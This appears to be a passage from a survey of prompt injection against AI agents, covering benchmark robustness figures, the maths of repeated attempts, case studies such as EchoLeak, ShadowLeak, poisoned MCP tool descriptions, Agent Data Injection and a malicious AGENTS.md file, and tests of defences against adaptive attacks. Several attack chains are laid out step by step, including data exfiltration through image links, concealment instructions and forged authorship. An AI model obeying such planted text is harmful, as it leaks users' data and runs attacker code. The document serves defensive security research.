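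The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.6 come from the news site VentureBeat. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the Opus 5 results from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The last two rows are from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

The figures don't show that Astra is four times as vulnerable as Opus 5, because the two companies used different sets of attacks. Anthropic's had 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, according to the Japanese site TechFeed, and OpenAI's had 1,810. GPT-5.6 Sol appears in both cards and did worse on OpenAI's set, which suggests that those attacks were harder, at least for that model. Opus 5 is probably more robust than Astra, given how large the gap is, but we can't tell from these figures by how much. OpenAI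 also tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, and differences in safeguards could affect the comparison.

These benchmarks reuse adaptive attackers' work as a fixed set of attacks. The 15 attempts use ready-made attacks, whereas a person would study each failure and adapt. Gray Swan also gives developers the attacks that beat their own models, to help them improve. This helps security, but it could make later models score better on similar attacks than on new ones.

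OpenAI tests its models by having an automated attacker, GPT-Red, attack them repeatedly, and it reports the share of individual queries that each model withstands. For indirect injections, this share rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for Astra. However, OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train its models, so the test may not show how Astra would do against an unfamiliar attacker.

The same test separates direct attacks, which come from the user, from indirect attacks, which come from outside content. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) points out that GPT-5.6 resisted direct attacks better. Astra also did slightly better against direct attacks, withstanding 99.99% of them. These results fit the concern that protection against attacks from the user doesn't fully carry over to tool results, although the two sets of attacks also had different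 goals.

Attack success also depends on the kind of work the agent does. Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but with a graphical interface the success rate over 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. For the later Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reports a 7.03% success rate for single attempts in coding, or 2.09% with safeguards. The Opus 4.8 test used an adaptive attacker and may have been harder, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that the newer model was weaker. No attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, but this doesn't rule out a low success rate in other scenarios.

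### The risk from repeated attempts

A small success rate can add up when an agent meets many payloads. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$P_n = 1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.02$ and $n = 100$, the chance that every attempt fails is $0.98^{100}$, or about 13%, so the attacker has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. With 35 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 50%.

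$p$ should be the success rate for one attempt. The 2.0% for Opus 5 already covers 15 attempts, so using it as $p$ would count the repetition twice. The model's rate for one attempt is 0.2%, which gives about an 18% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and 86% in 1,000. $n$ is the number of times the agent reads a payload, and most web pages and emails don't contain one.

Attempts are rarely independent in practice. Opus 4.5 had a rate of 4.7% for one attempt, so the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. The likely reason is that some scenarios are easy to attack and others nearly impossible, and more tries do little in the second group. If $q$ is the success rate in a particular scenario and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over scenarios, then

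$$1-\mathbb{E}\big[(1-q)^n\big]\;\le\;1-\big(1-\mathbb{E}[q]\big)^n$$

The right-hand side is the simple formula applied to the average success rate, so it overstates the risk whenever success rates differ between scenarios. In an extreme case, attacks always work in 2% of scenarios and never in the rest. The average rate is 2%, but someone who makes 100 attempts in one randomly chosen scenario still has only a 2% chance of success.

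An attacker who improves the payload after each failure is more likely to succeed on the hundredth try than on the first, so a formula that estimates the risk of repeated attempts from the first try's success rate could understate it. A defender can also respond between attempts by blocking the attacker's account or fixing the weakness.

When agents use the same model and read the same poisoned page, a payload that works on one will probably work on many of the others. If 100 employees at a company have such agents and the success rate is 2%, the expected number of compromised agents is two, whether or not the outcomes are independent. But when the outcomes are closely linked, the company will usually have no compromised agents and occasionally have dozens.

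## Vulnerability reports from deployed agents

Security researchers also attack products that people already use, not just agents set up for contests and benchmarks, and they usually tell the vendor before they publish. Their reports show that an attack can get past a real product's filters and use its permissions. But in most of these reports the researchers played both attacker and victim, so a report of a serious flaw isn't evidence that anyone lost data.

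### From web pages to inboxes

Greshake and colleagues first demonstrated these attacks against real applications in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), they used hidden text on a web page to make a chatbot override its system rules. In another early case, hidden instructions in a page's HTML made Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, try to phish its users.

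Such attacks became more serious once companies connected chatbots to private data. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw that a researcher found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in February 2024. A phishing email made the assistant search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link, using invisible characters. The attacker received the data only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July.

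### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, which the company Aim Security found in January 2025, removed the need for a click. It also targeted Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using the emails and files they have access to. The attack went as follows:

1. The attacker emails an employee. The email contains instructions for Copilot but reads like an ordinary business request to the employee, and Microsoft's injection classifier doesn't flag it.
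2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work, and the software retrieves the attacker's email along with internal documents.
3. Copilot follows the instructions and puts sensitive details into the web address of an image in its answer. Microsoft's filter removed ordinary external links but missed a variant in which the address appears separately, at the end of the text.
4. The employee's app tries to load the image. A security policy blocks requests to unknown sites, so the address goes through a Microsoft Teams service that the policy allows. This service then contacts the attacker's server and delivers the data.

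The email also included an instruction for Copilot not to mention the email, so the employee would see at most a broken image. Researchers call this a zero-click attack, although the employee had to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email.

The data leaked when the app displayed the answer. This required no tool for sending messages, so a check on outgoing tool calls would probably have missed it. The attack depended on the model following the email's instructions, but it also needed gaps in a classifier, a link filter and a web policy. Microsoft could fix those gaps without making the model better at ignoring strangers' instructions.

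Microsoft began fixing EchoLeak in April 2025 and finished the server-side fix in May, before Aim Security published the attack in June. According to Reddy and Gujral, the changes included removing the unusual links and embedded images from incoming external content. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers, so EchoLeak was a researcher's demonstration.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which prompt injection caused concrete data theft in a production system. That claim is hard to reconcile with the 2024 Copilot flaw, which also sent data out of a production system. A safer description of EchoLeak is an early case that needed no click.

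A similar attack, ShadowLeak, worked without the user's browser. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how it targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that browses the web and writes reports, when a user had connected it to Gmail. An email with visually hidden instructions told the agent to find sensitive data in the inbox and visit a web address containing that data. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and the monitoring software at the user's company might have recorded nothing. The researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and it was fixed in early August. This was also a demonstration, with no evidence of victims.

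### Poisoned tool descriptions

Many agents now connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. An MCP server provides tools with descriptions, which the model reads to decide when and how to call each tool. Invariant Labs showed in April 2025 that an attacker could hide instructions in these descriptions. Such an attack can reach more agents than an email sent to one inbox, because every agent that uses the tool receives its description.

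In a 2026 post on its security blog, Microsoft describes an attack on an agent that helps a finance team with invoices. One of the agent's three tools comes from an outside company and checks suppliers' bank details. The team's service owner has approved the tool, but nobody has done a separate security review.

A developer then updates the tool's server. The tool's name and its summary for users stay the same, but the description the model reads now contains a hidden instruction to collect the last 30 unpaid invoices, summarise them and include the summary in every bank check, supposedly to detect fraud. Some systems accept a changed description without requiring new approval, so the new text takes effect immediately.

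When an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent gathers the invoices and sends a summary of them with its request. The server returns a plausible result and forwards the invoice data to the attacker. The agent had permission for every step, so the attack may not trigger an alarm. Microsoft recommends reviewing changes to a tool description as carefully as changes to the system prompt.

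Microsoft says such attacks appeared in 2026 "against a growing range of enterprise agents", but it names no affected organisation and gives no count. The finance team it describes seems to be an illustration, so the example is not a documented attack or a demonstration on a particular company's system.

The programs that connect the model to the server could check the descriptions, but many don't. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, tested seven such programs and found that five did no static validation, meaning they didn't examine descriptions before passing them to the model. Some programs ask the user to approve each call, but the user may have to scroll sideways to see all the data the agent is about to send, so an attacker can put stolen credentials beyond the visible part.

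Huang and colleagues used the same model in six of the seven programs and got different security outcomes. They conclude that the choice of program matters more than the choice of model. Their test supports only the weaker claim that the program matters, because comparing the two would also require varying the model.

### An audit of published tools

A tool's description can be malicious without containing a hidden command. In *Les Dissonances*, a paper for the NDSS security conference in February 2026, Li, Cui and colleagues tested whether an agent would call a malicious tool described as an aid to another tool. For example, a published tool for searching YouTube needs its input as a comma-separated list. The researchers wrote a second tool, described as preparing such lists. The agent called it before each search, so it could change the search terms or copy the user's query to another server.

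Agents used these helpers even when they didn't need them. GPT-4o-mini could already convert company names to stock symbols, but it still called a tool for looking them up.

Li and colleagues collected 281 tools published for two agent frameworks, LangChain and LlamaIndex. They tested 66, leaving out tools that required a paid account or complicated setup. A program generated malicious helpers for each published tool and tried to run them before or after it. In the table, "hijacked" means the agent called the helper as part of the task, "harvested" means the helper obtained data connected with the published tool, and "polluted" means it altered that tool's input or results.

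| Framework | Collected | Tested | Hijacked | Harvested | Polluted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | 166 | 37 | 27 | 27 | 22 |
| LlamaIndex | 115 | 29 | 23 | 21 | 23 |
| Total | 281 | 66 | 50 | 48 | 45 |

The audit demonstrated an attack in which the researchers' own tools inserted themselves and the published tools were the targets. It didn't search for malicious tools among the 281, so the 76% hijacking rate doesn't mean that three-quarters of published tools are malicious.

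A published tool counted as vulnerable if the attack worked in at least one of five rounds with the malicious helper running either first or second. This standard is lenient, but the attack worked repeatedly on most of the hijacked tools. Among them, the median success rate was 100% when the helper ran first, and 60% or 80%, depending on the framework, when it ran second. The attack requires a developer to install the helper, which Li and colleagues consider realistic because developers often import tools in bundles and repositories do little security vetting.

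With the helper placed first, hijacking succeeded 75% of the time on GPT-4o, 58% on gpt-oss-120b and 26% on Llama 4 Scout, which often called tools in the wrong order or with invalid inputs. This fits the idea that a more capable model can be easier to exploit because it is better at inferring how the tools are supposed to work together. But GPT-4o had generated the helpers, which may have made them more effective on that model.

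### Agent Data Injection

The malicious helpers relied on false claims about what a tool could do. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead describes attacks that falsify the labels an agent uses to identify things, such as the author's name on a comment or the number assigned to a button.

They divide the data an agent reads into two parts. Trusted data, $D_T$, comes from the tool itself, such as the sender's address that an email service attaches to a message. Untrusted data, $D_U$, is text that other people can write, such as the body of the email. The attacker adds a payload, $D_A$, to the untrusted part. If $I$ stands for the system prompt and the user's request, and $\|$ for embedding one text in another, an ordinary injection works when

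$$\mathrm{LLM}\big(I,(D_T,\;D_U\,\|\,D_A)\big)\approx \mathrm{LLM}\big(I\,\|\,D_A,\;(D_T,D_U)\big)$$

The model behaves almost as if the payload were part of its instructions. Agent Data Injection (ADI) works when

$$\mathrm{LLM}\big(I,(D_T,\;D_U\,\|\,D_A)\big)\approx \mathrm{LLM}\big(I,\;(D_T\,\|\,D_A,\;D_U)\big)$$

Now the model behaves almost as if the tool itself had supplied the payload.

Suppose a user asks an agent for the official forecast for Leeds, and an attacker controls the notes field in the weather service's response. The attacker fills the field with text that looks like the end of one record and the start of another, labelled as the official forecast and predicting snow. The agent then reports snow as the official forecast. The payload contains no request, and the agent has done what the user asked, but with false data.

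Tools separate records and fields with punctuation such as quotation marks and braces. Ordinary software recognises only the exact punctuation, and can escape a quotation mark inside a comment, which means marking it so that it doesn't end the field. Language models are less strict, and in Choi and colleagues' tests they often accepted escaped quotation marks, curly ones or even dollar signs as boundaries. Choi and colleagues believe they were the first to exploit such inexact separators systematically, but the general idea is not entirely new. Chang and colleagues had already found in 2025 that forged chat markers still worked after random changes to their characters.

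One of the attacks targets coding agents that read discussions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code:

1. A developer asks the agent to fix an error using the advice of the project's maintainer, the person in charge of the code.
2. The agent fetches the discussion, in which each comment comes with its author's name and role.
3. The attacker has posted a comment containing text that imitates a second comment, apparently by a maintainer, with a command that seems to fix the error.
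4. The model takes the single comment for two and proposes to run the command.
5. The agent asks the developer for approval and explains that the command came from the maintainer. If the developer agrees, the attacker's code runs on the developer's computer.

This worked on Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Choi and colleagues think developers are likely to approve the command because the agent's explanation repeats the false attribution.

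In a related attack on the same three products, a contributor submits malicious code with a description that imitates the record of an earlier tool call. The false record shows harmless code, so the agent treats the submission as already read and adds the malicious code to the project without checking it.

Another attack targets agents that operate web pages. Before the agent sees a page, its software makes a summary in which each button has a number. The attacker writes a product review that seems to contain a "Read More" button with the same number as the page's real "Buy Now" button. An agent that is summarising reviews tries to click "Read More" and makes a purchase instead. Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and an open-source agent called Nanobrowser were all vulnerable. Claude in Chrome asked the user to confirm the click but didn't show which button it was about to press. The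 attack failed on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas because it gives buttons random identifiers that an attacker can't easily predict.

These were all demonstrations by researchers. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI acknowledged the reports, but Nanobrowser had not replied. The paper doesn't describe any fixes.

Across six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the attacks succeeded 31% to 43% of the time on data in JSON, a common format for tool results, and 33% to 100% of the time on web page summaries. In a separate test using AgentDojo, 108 ADI attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time against an agent using GPT-5.2, compared with 0.2% for 935 ordinary injections. The gap is partly because the ordinary injections were AgentDojo's existing ones, which developers have had time to train against, while the ADI attacks were new.

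### Why ADI strains the definition of prompt injection

Prompt injection, as defined earlier, makes an agent do a task its user didn't ask for. The "Buy Now" attack fits this definition if judged by its result, since the user never asked to buy anything, but not if judged by what the agent was trying to do, which was to read reviews. It also falls outside Hashemi Natanzi and Tang's definition, which requires the model to treat the attacker's content as instructions.

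Choi and colleagues still classify ADI as indirect prompt injection because the attacker has the same access and can cause the same kinds of harm. That is reasonable for deciding which risks to protect against, but it can mislead someone choosing a detector. Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2, an injection detector, flagged 326 of the 935 ordinary injections but none of the 108 ADI payloads. Another check, which compares the agent's actions with the user's request, allowed 94 of the 108 attacks because the agent was still doing the user's task.

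Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that separating data from instructions fails to detect attacks that manipulate the context, and also makes agents behave worse in legitimate cases. ADI illustrates the first problem, because an agent could keep data and instructions perfectly separate and still believe a false author name. A defence would also have to track where each piece of data came from.

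Of the three kinds of attack defined at the start, ADI is closest to register manipulation, because the payload changes who or what seems to have produced the text. Unlike in the earlier examples, the false source doesn't have to accompany a request. In PoisonedRAG, the model treated a document's planted falsehood about the world as true, whereas in ADI it treats a stranger's text as the tool's own record.

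### Cases from late 2026

Some reports from late 2026 go beyond demonstrations. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* describes a malicious file that the security company Forever Security found in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. The file was called AGENTS.md, a name that coding agents look for because developers use such files for standing instructions. It looked like ordinary engineering notes but contained instructions for the agent to install malware and send out session tokens, which can give an attacker access to the user's accounts.

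Forever Security reports that it stopped the attack before any serious damage. This is the clearest case here of an attack on a real target, though the evidence is the account of a company that sells protection. The company doesn't know how the file arrived but suspects that a compromised website made the browser download it. It reproduced the attack on Codex and Claude Code, and argues that there is no bug to patch because agents are meant to follow these files. The file's name already gave it authority, so the attacker didn't need to make a tool result look authoritative.

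Alibaba Cloud said in December 2026 that it would stop sending AI agents prompts that asked for local data and for their operating instructions, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). The company had used the prompts to counter abuse, but an agent that complied could have disclosed its user's data. Since the operator of an online service may write the payload itself, developers can't assume that only comments and other users' posts are risky.

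Between July and October 2026, the security company Ox Security searched 542,207 open-source components for malicious ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*. It found prompt injection or tool poisoning in 22% of the MCP servers it flagged as suspicious and in 26% of the flagged agent skills, which are packages of instructions that teach an agent a task. 82% of the servers, presumably the flagged ones, were malicious in the first version it observed. If so, the silent update in Microsoft's scenario is less common than a server that is malicious from the start, and reviewing changes to a description would miss most malicious servers.

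### Whether register or self-effacement was decisive

None of these reports describes a payload that set aside the model's identity or judgement. One likely reason is that the attackers mostly asked for normal work, such as searching an inbox or running a command, so there was often no refusal to overcome. Short incident descriptions may also omit parts of the payload, so this is only weak evidence that attackers never use such text.

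There is better evidence for register manipulation. In EchoLeak, the email got past the classifier because it read like a request to a human colleague. Reddy and Gujral write that a blunt command to Copilot would have triggered the classifier, so the wording seems to have been necessary at that step. However, they give no detection rates for the two wordings, and the attack also relied on the flaws in the link filter and the web policy.

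The forged GitHub comment comes closest to a direct comparison. The coding agents generally refused to run a command from an unknown user but ran it when it seemed to come from a maintainer. The apparent author made the difference only because the developer had asked for the maintainer's advice. The agents were following the developer's rule about whom to trust, so the result doesn't show that an official voice would weaken a refusal that comes from safety training.

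Microsoft's false fraud check and the engineering notes in the Downloads folder are also written in an official or technical register. Neither report compares the payload with a plainly worded version of the same request.

### What the reports leave out

Researchers publish the attacks that work. The failed attack on ChatGPT Atlas was reported only because the same attack succeeded on three other products. Reports of attacks on live products don't give the number of failed attempts, so nobody can calculate a success rate. The success rates for ADI and the malicious helper tools come from the researchers' own test setups.

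The reports also can't show how common attacks are. In July 2026, Constantin reported in *AI agent security* that four research teams had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days. That shows how active the researchers were, but criminals may have been much more or less active. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji of the security company Conscia says that attacks on agents' memory have mainly been demonstrated by researchers and aren't yet widely used by attackers.

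Huang and colleagues cite a study that found tool poisoning in 5.5% of 1,899 open-source MCP servers. Ox Security's 22% figure covers only servers that already looked suspicious, so the two can't be compared directly. Neither figure measures how many agents connected to a poisoned server or followed its instructions.

Severity scores rate how much damage a flaw could do and how easily an attacker could exploit it, so they don't measure frequency either. Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

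A vendor's statement that it knows of no victims is limited evidence that there were none. The EchoLeak email contained an instruction for Copilot to conceal its source, and ShadowLeak's request might not have appeared in the customer's own records. A company could therefore lose data through such an attack without noticing, and would have to rely on the vendor's logs to find out.

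## Tests of defences at the input, the tool boundary and the action

Microsoft stopped EchoLeak by closing the specific gaps it used. Researchers have also built general defences. Some mark, change or remove outside text before the agent reads it, and others check each action before the software carries it out. A few redesign the agent so that outside text never reaches the model that decides what to do. Many of these defences stopped nearly every attack in their designers' tests, which mostly used fixed payloads. Adaptive attacks, which search for a payload that beats a given defence, have since broken many of them.

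### Two adaptive retests

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. They used three kinds of automated search and a contest with over 500 human entrants, and chose the method they thought most likely to beat each defence. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

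These attackers had a lot of computing power and sometimes inside information, such as a detector's confidence score. On a selected set of scenarios, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human entrants together succeeded on all of them. The human result shows that a working payload exists for each scenario, but not how likely any single attacker is to succeed. The success rates also can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers tested each defence on the benchmark its designers had used.

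*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes a weaker attacker, who doesn't know the user's request or which defence is running, and sees only how often a payload works. As in IterInject, a language model starts from existing payloads and rewrites them using the results of earlier tries. AutoDojo tries each version on every user task that involves reading the poisoned text, ranks the versions by number of successes, and keeps the best new one after six rounds.

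The table gives results in percent for GPT-4o-mini on 389 AgentDojo cases. "User tasks" is the share of user tasks the agent completed when there was no attack.

| Defence | Where it acts | User tasks | Fixed attack | AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.7 | 58.6 | 52.4 |
| Reminder before each tool result | Inbound text | 68.4 | 39.3 | 40.4 |
| Spotlighting | Inbound text | 59.6 | 51.7 | 46.8 |
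| PromptGuard | Inbound text | 63.2 | 54.2 | 49.4 |
| PIGuard | Inbound text | 43.9 | 0.0 | 28.0 |
| ProtectAI | Inbound text | 47.4 | 7.2 | 15.4 |
| DataFilter | Inbound text | 64.9 | 12.6 | 33.4 |
| Progent | Actions | 63.2 | 8.2 | 7.7 |
| DRIFT | Actions | 49.1 | 2.6 | 6.4 |
| ROPE | Actions | 59.6 | 6.4 | 4.4 |
| CaMeL | Whole design | 26.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

In several rows, AutoDojo did worse than the fixed attack because Ma and colleagues required it to produce a new payload even when an old one worked better. A real attacker would use whichever attack worked better, so the higher of the two figures is the better estimate of the risk.

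GPT-4o-mini is also an easy target. On Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time and AutoDojo 1.8%. A defence tested only on Haiku would therefore show a low attack success rate even if it had no effect.

### Marking untrusted text

Spotlighting puts markers around every tool result, and the system prompt tells the agent never to follow instructions between them. In the weather example, the forecast and the attacker's station notes would both be inside the markers. Spotlighting adds little time. In *AttriGuard*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured 12.6 seconds per task with it and 11.5 without it on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

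Nasr and colleagues tested spotlighting alongside prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the tool result. Fixed attacks on these defences succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but the automated search succeeded over 95% of the time against both. The human entrants found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching. One payload that beat sandwiching presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted, so repeating the user's request doesn't help much against it.

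Other tests suggest that spotlighting is weak even against fixed attacks. It reduced the fixed attack's success rate by only seven percentage points in the table above. In He and colleagues' tests on Gemini, four fixed attacks succeeded 18.3% of the time on average with spotlighting and 16.9% without it. The 1% figure may therefore be due more to the choice of model and attack than to the markers. The theory of role confusion would predict a small effect, since markers don't change how the text inside them sounds.

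Developers can also train a model to treat marked text as data, much as they train it to prioritise instructions by source. Meta SecAlign is trained this way, and its designers reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against it 2% of the time. Nasr and colleagues raised this rate to 96% with adaptive attacks found by automated search, while He and colleagues, who also searched automatically, reached only 24.6%. The result of an adaptive test therefore also depends heavily on how good the search is.

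### Detecting and removing injections

PIGuard is a small classifier trained to recognise injections. In AutoDojo, software splits each tool result into sentences and deletes any that PIGuard flags before the agent reads the rest. PIGuard blocked every fixed attack on all five models that Ma and colleagues tested on AgentDojo. General chat-safety classifiers screening tool results stopped only about a quarter of INFUSE's attacks.

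AutoDojo then reached 28.0% on GPT-4o-mini and between 0.8% and 10.5% on the other four. In one case, the user asked the agent to pay a bill, and the attacker wanted the money sent to a different account. The fixed payload was a message to the assistant in the user's name, and PIGuard deleted nearly all of it. AutoDojo wrote the payload as part of the bill, with a small fee, the attacker's account number and a notice that the payment details had changed. PIGuard deleted none of it, and the agent paid the attacker.

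Both versions had the same goal, so this is a fairly clear case of register manipulation. It also resembles Agent Data Injection, because the second payload is false data and contains no explicit command for a filter to detect.

The filter also deletes useful text. In runs without an attack, the share of user tasks completed fell with PIGuard from 66.7% to 43.9% on GPT-4o-mini and from 89.5% to 45.6% on DeepSeek V4 Flash.

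Nasr and colleagues' search, which had access to each detector's confidence score, succeeded against PIGuard 71% of the time and against three other detectors, including Google's Model Armor, over 90% of the time. When Ma and colleagues gave their own search PIGuard's scores and the reasons for each failure, its success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%, as it began to produce payloads that got past the filter but had less effect on the agent. Entrants in the LLMail-Inject contest faced the same trade-off between evading the filter and affecting the agent. The difference between Nasr's and Ma's results probably has more to do with how long each search ran and which models it attacked than with the detector scores.

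Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptArmor*, replace the small classifier with a general-purpose language model, which they call the guardrail model. It works like this:

1. The software gives the guardrail model a tool result and asks whether it contains an injected instruction.
2. If the answer is yes, the guardrail model copies out the injected part.
3. The software finds those words in the original, allowing for differences in spacing and punctuation, and deletes them.
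4. The agent continues with what is left.

Deleting only the injected part lets the agent finish the user's task. Without a defence, at least one of four fixed payloads worked in 54.5% of cases on an agent running GPT-4.1. When GPT-4.1 was also the guardrail model, none of the payloads worked, and the share of user tasks completed under attack rose from 64.3% to 72.0%. The guardrail model flagged 0.56% of clean tool results and missed 0.13% of contaminated ones. Older models were much worse, with GPT-3.5 flagging 11.2% of clean results and missing 15.7% of contaminated ones.

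The payloads and AgentDojo are public, so a guardrail model may have seen them in training. Shi et al. argue against this because PromptArmor still worked with GPT-3.5, which predates AgentDojo, and a test on GPT-4.1 found little sign of memorisation. The first argument is not very strong, given how much worse GPT-3.5 did. He et al. suspect that recent models have seen this style of attack even if they haven't memorised the benchmark.

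Shi et al. report that PromptArmor also resists adaptive attacks, but He et al. got past it with a search program. They gave the program a description of the defence, feedback on each failure, and 200 tries at each of 61 AgentDojo cases. It succeeded in 29.5% of cases on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 41.0% on Llama 3.3 70B, although fixed attacks had never worked on the same cases. One successful payload described the theft of Slack messages as a routine step in onboarding a new colleague. He et al. tested PromptArmor as a rival to their own defence, so an independent retest would be useful, but their result fits the pattern of the invoice that passed PIGuard.

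PromptArmor makes the agent slower. The average task took 21.1 seconds on Gemini instead of 11.5, and 17.7 on Llama instead of 14.2.

### Passing on only the needed fields

A defence can pick out the data the agent needs and discard the rest, instead of looking for an attack. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) describes a defence in which a model states before each tool call what data it expects, in what format, and within what limits. When the result arrives, the model extracts only the data that fit. For the forecast in Leeds, it might ask for a temperature and a chance of rain between 0 and 100. Neither the "station notes" field nor the request to say "marigold" would reach the agent.

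This doesn't work when the agent needs a long piece of free text, such as an email to summarise. For these cases, Yu and colleagues added a second check. A model reads the text, and the software detects whether the model tries to call a tool. If it does, the model removes the words that prompted the call.

The table shows how the two steps together performed against the strongest of three fixed attacks.

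| Model | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended | User tasks without attack, undefended | User tasks without attack, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 26.5% | 0.5% | 61.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.2% | 0.0% | 49.5% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 29.8% | 0.1% | 83.5% | 45.4% |

Yu and colleagues call the agent's performance under attack competitive, but that overstates it, given how many ordinary tasks the agent failed. The check for tool calls seems to cause many of these failures, because the model often mistakes harmless text for a trigger. With extraction alone, Qwen3-32B completed 63.9% of ordinary tasks, or 72.2% when the extracting model could also see the whole conversation. Attacks still succeeded only about 1% of the time on average. A developer who could accept that rate would do better to leave out the check for tool calls, at least with this model.

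None of these tests used an adaptive attack. Yu and colleagues acknowledge one weakness that an attacker could exploit without any search. A false payment detail, like the planted account number in the earlier supplier example, can pass because it has the right format. The invoice that got past PIGuard would probably pass too, since the agent needs an account number from a bill.

### Detectors for retrieved passages

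In a RAG system, the detector can check retrieved passages before they reach the model. Rai's detector processes each passage together with the user's question, because whether a sentence is an attack can depend on its context. For example, an instruction to delete all previous output is normal in the manual for a disk utility but out of place in a news story.

Rai tested this with 120 pairs of passages. The two passages in each pair contained the same sentence, which was legitimate documentation in one and an injection in the other. Rai's detector classified both passages correctly in 75% of pairs, compared with 54% for ProtectAI's classifier, 27% for Llama Guard and 17.5% for a keyword filter. In Rai's main test, Meta's Prompt-Guard-86M caught 90% of the malicious passages but also flagged 69% of the harmless ones, compared with 2.6% for Rai's detector.

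A language model generated the passages for both training and testing, so the detector may do worse on text that real attackers write. Rai does not claim that the detector withstands adaptive attacks. The detector also misses fluent falsehoods, as the earlier PoisonedRAG result showed. Each check takes about 0.3 to 0.4 seconds, longer than Rai's target of less than 0.1 seconds.

The dataset includes 400 passages that redefine the assistant's role or permissions, and these are closer to self-effacement than anything in the other tests of inbound filters. But the detector only labels passages, so its accuracy doesn't show whether a model that reads a missed passage would answer a request it normally refuses.

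### How many alarms are real

A detector with low error rates can still produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Let $\pi$ be the share of tool results that are malicious, $\alpha$ the share of harmless results that the detector flags, and $\beta$ the share of malicious results that it misses. The probability that a flagged result is malicious is

$$P(\text{malicious}\mid\text{flagged})=\frac{(1-\beta)\,\pi}{(1-\beta)\,\pi+\alpha\,(1-\pi)}$$

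Suppose a detector misses 1% of malicious results and flags 1% of harmless ones, and one result in 10,000 is malicious. In a million results, 100 are malicious and the detector catches 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless results. Only 99 of its 10,098 alarms, or about 1%, are real.

At the error rates Shi and colleagues measured, about 1.8% of PromptArmor's alarms would be real with GPT-4.1 as the guardrail model, and 12.5% with GPT-4o. GPT-4o misses slightly more attacks, but a larger share of its alarms would be real because it flags only 0.07% of clean results, and when attacks are rare, that share depends mostly on the false alarm rate. For Rai's detector, about 0.4% of alarms would be real.

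Nobody knows how common malicious tool results are. Rai cites a survey of 1.2 billion web addresses that found confirmed injections on 11,700 pages, about one in 100,000. At that rate, only about one in a thousand alarms from a detector with 1% error rates would be real. But agents don't visit pages at random, and attackers put payloads where agents are likely to look. The survey may also have missed some injections. The share of malicious content could be much higher in a company mailbox under active attack.

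The harm from a false alarm depends on how the system handles flagged text. A person reviewing the alarms would see about 100 false ones for each real one and might soon stop reading them carefully. Software that deletes flagged text needs no reviewer, but it may remove information the agent needs. At a 1% false-alarm rate, an agent that reads 100 harmless results has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm, if errors are independent.

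Benchmarks made up mostly of attacks don't reveal this problem. It also affects checks on actions, since nearly all of an agent's tool calls are legitimate.

### Testing what caused a tool call

A payload can take any form, but an attacker who wants an email sent needs the agent to call the email tool. Defences at the action stage are designed to detect whether the user's request or outside text led to that call.

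MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise the tool results. If the agent makes the same call again, the call must have come from the results, so MELON treats it as an attack. Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker did not know about MELON. The rate rose to 95% when the attacker knew how MELON worked, because the attacker could then add an instruction to ignore the payload during a summary.

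AttriGuard reverses the test. It keeps the user's request and weakens the outside text. In principle, it estimates what He and colleagues call the control effect of the tool results on a call $c$ at step $t$:

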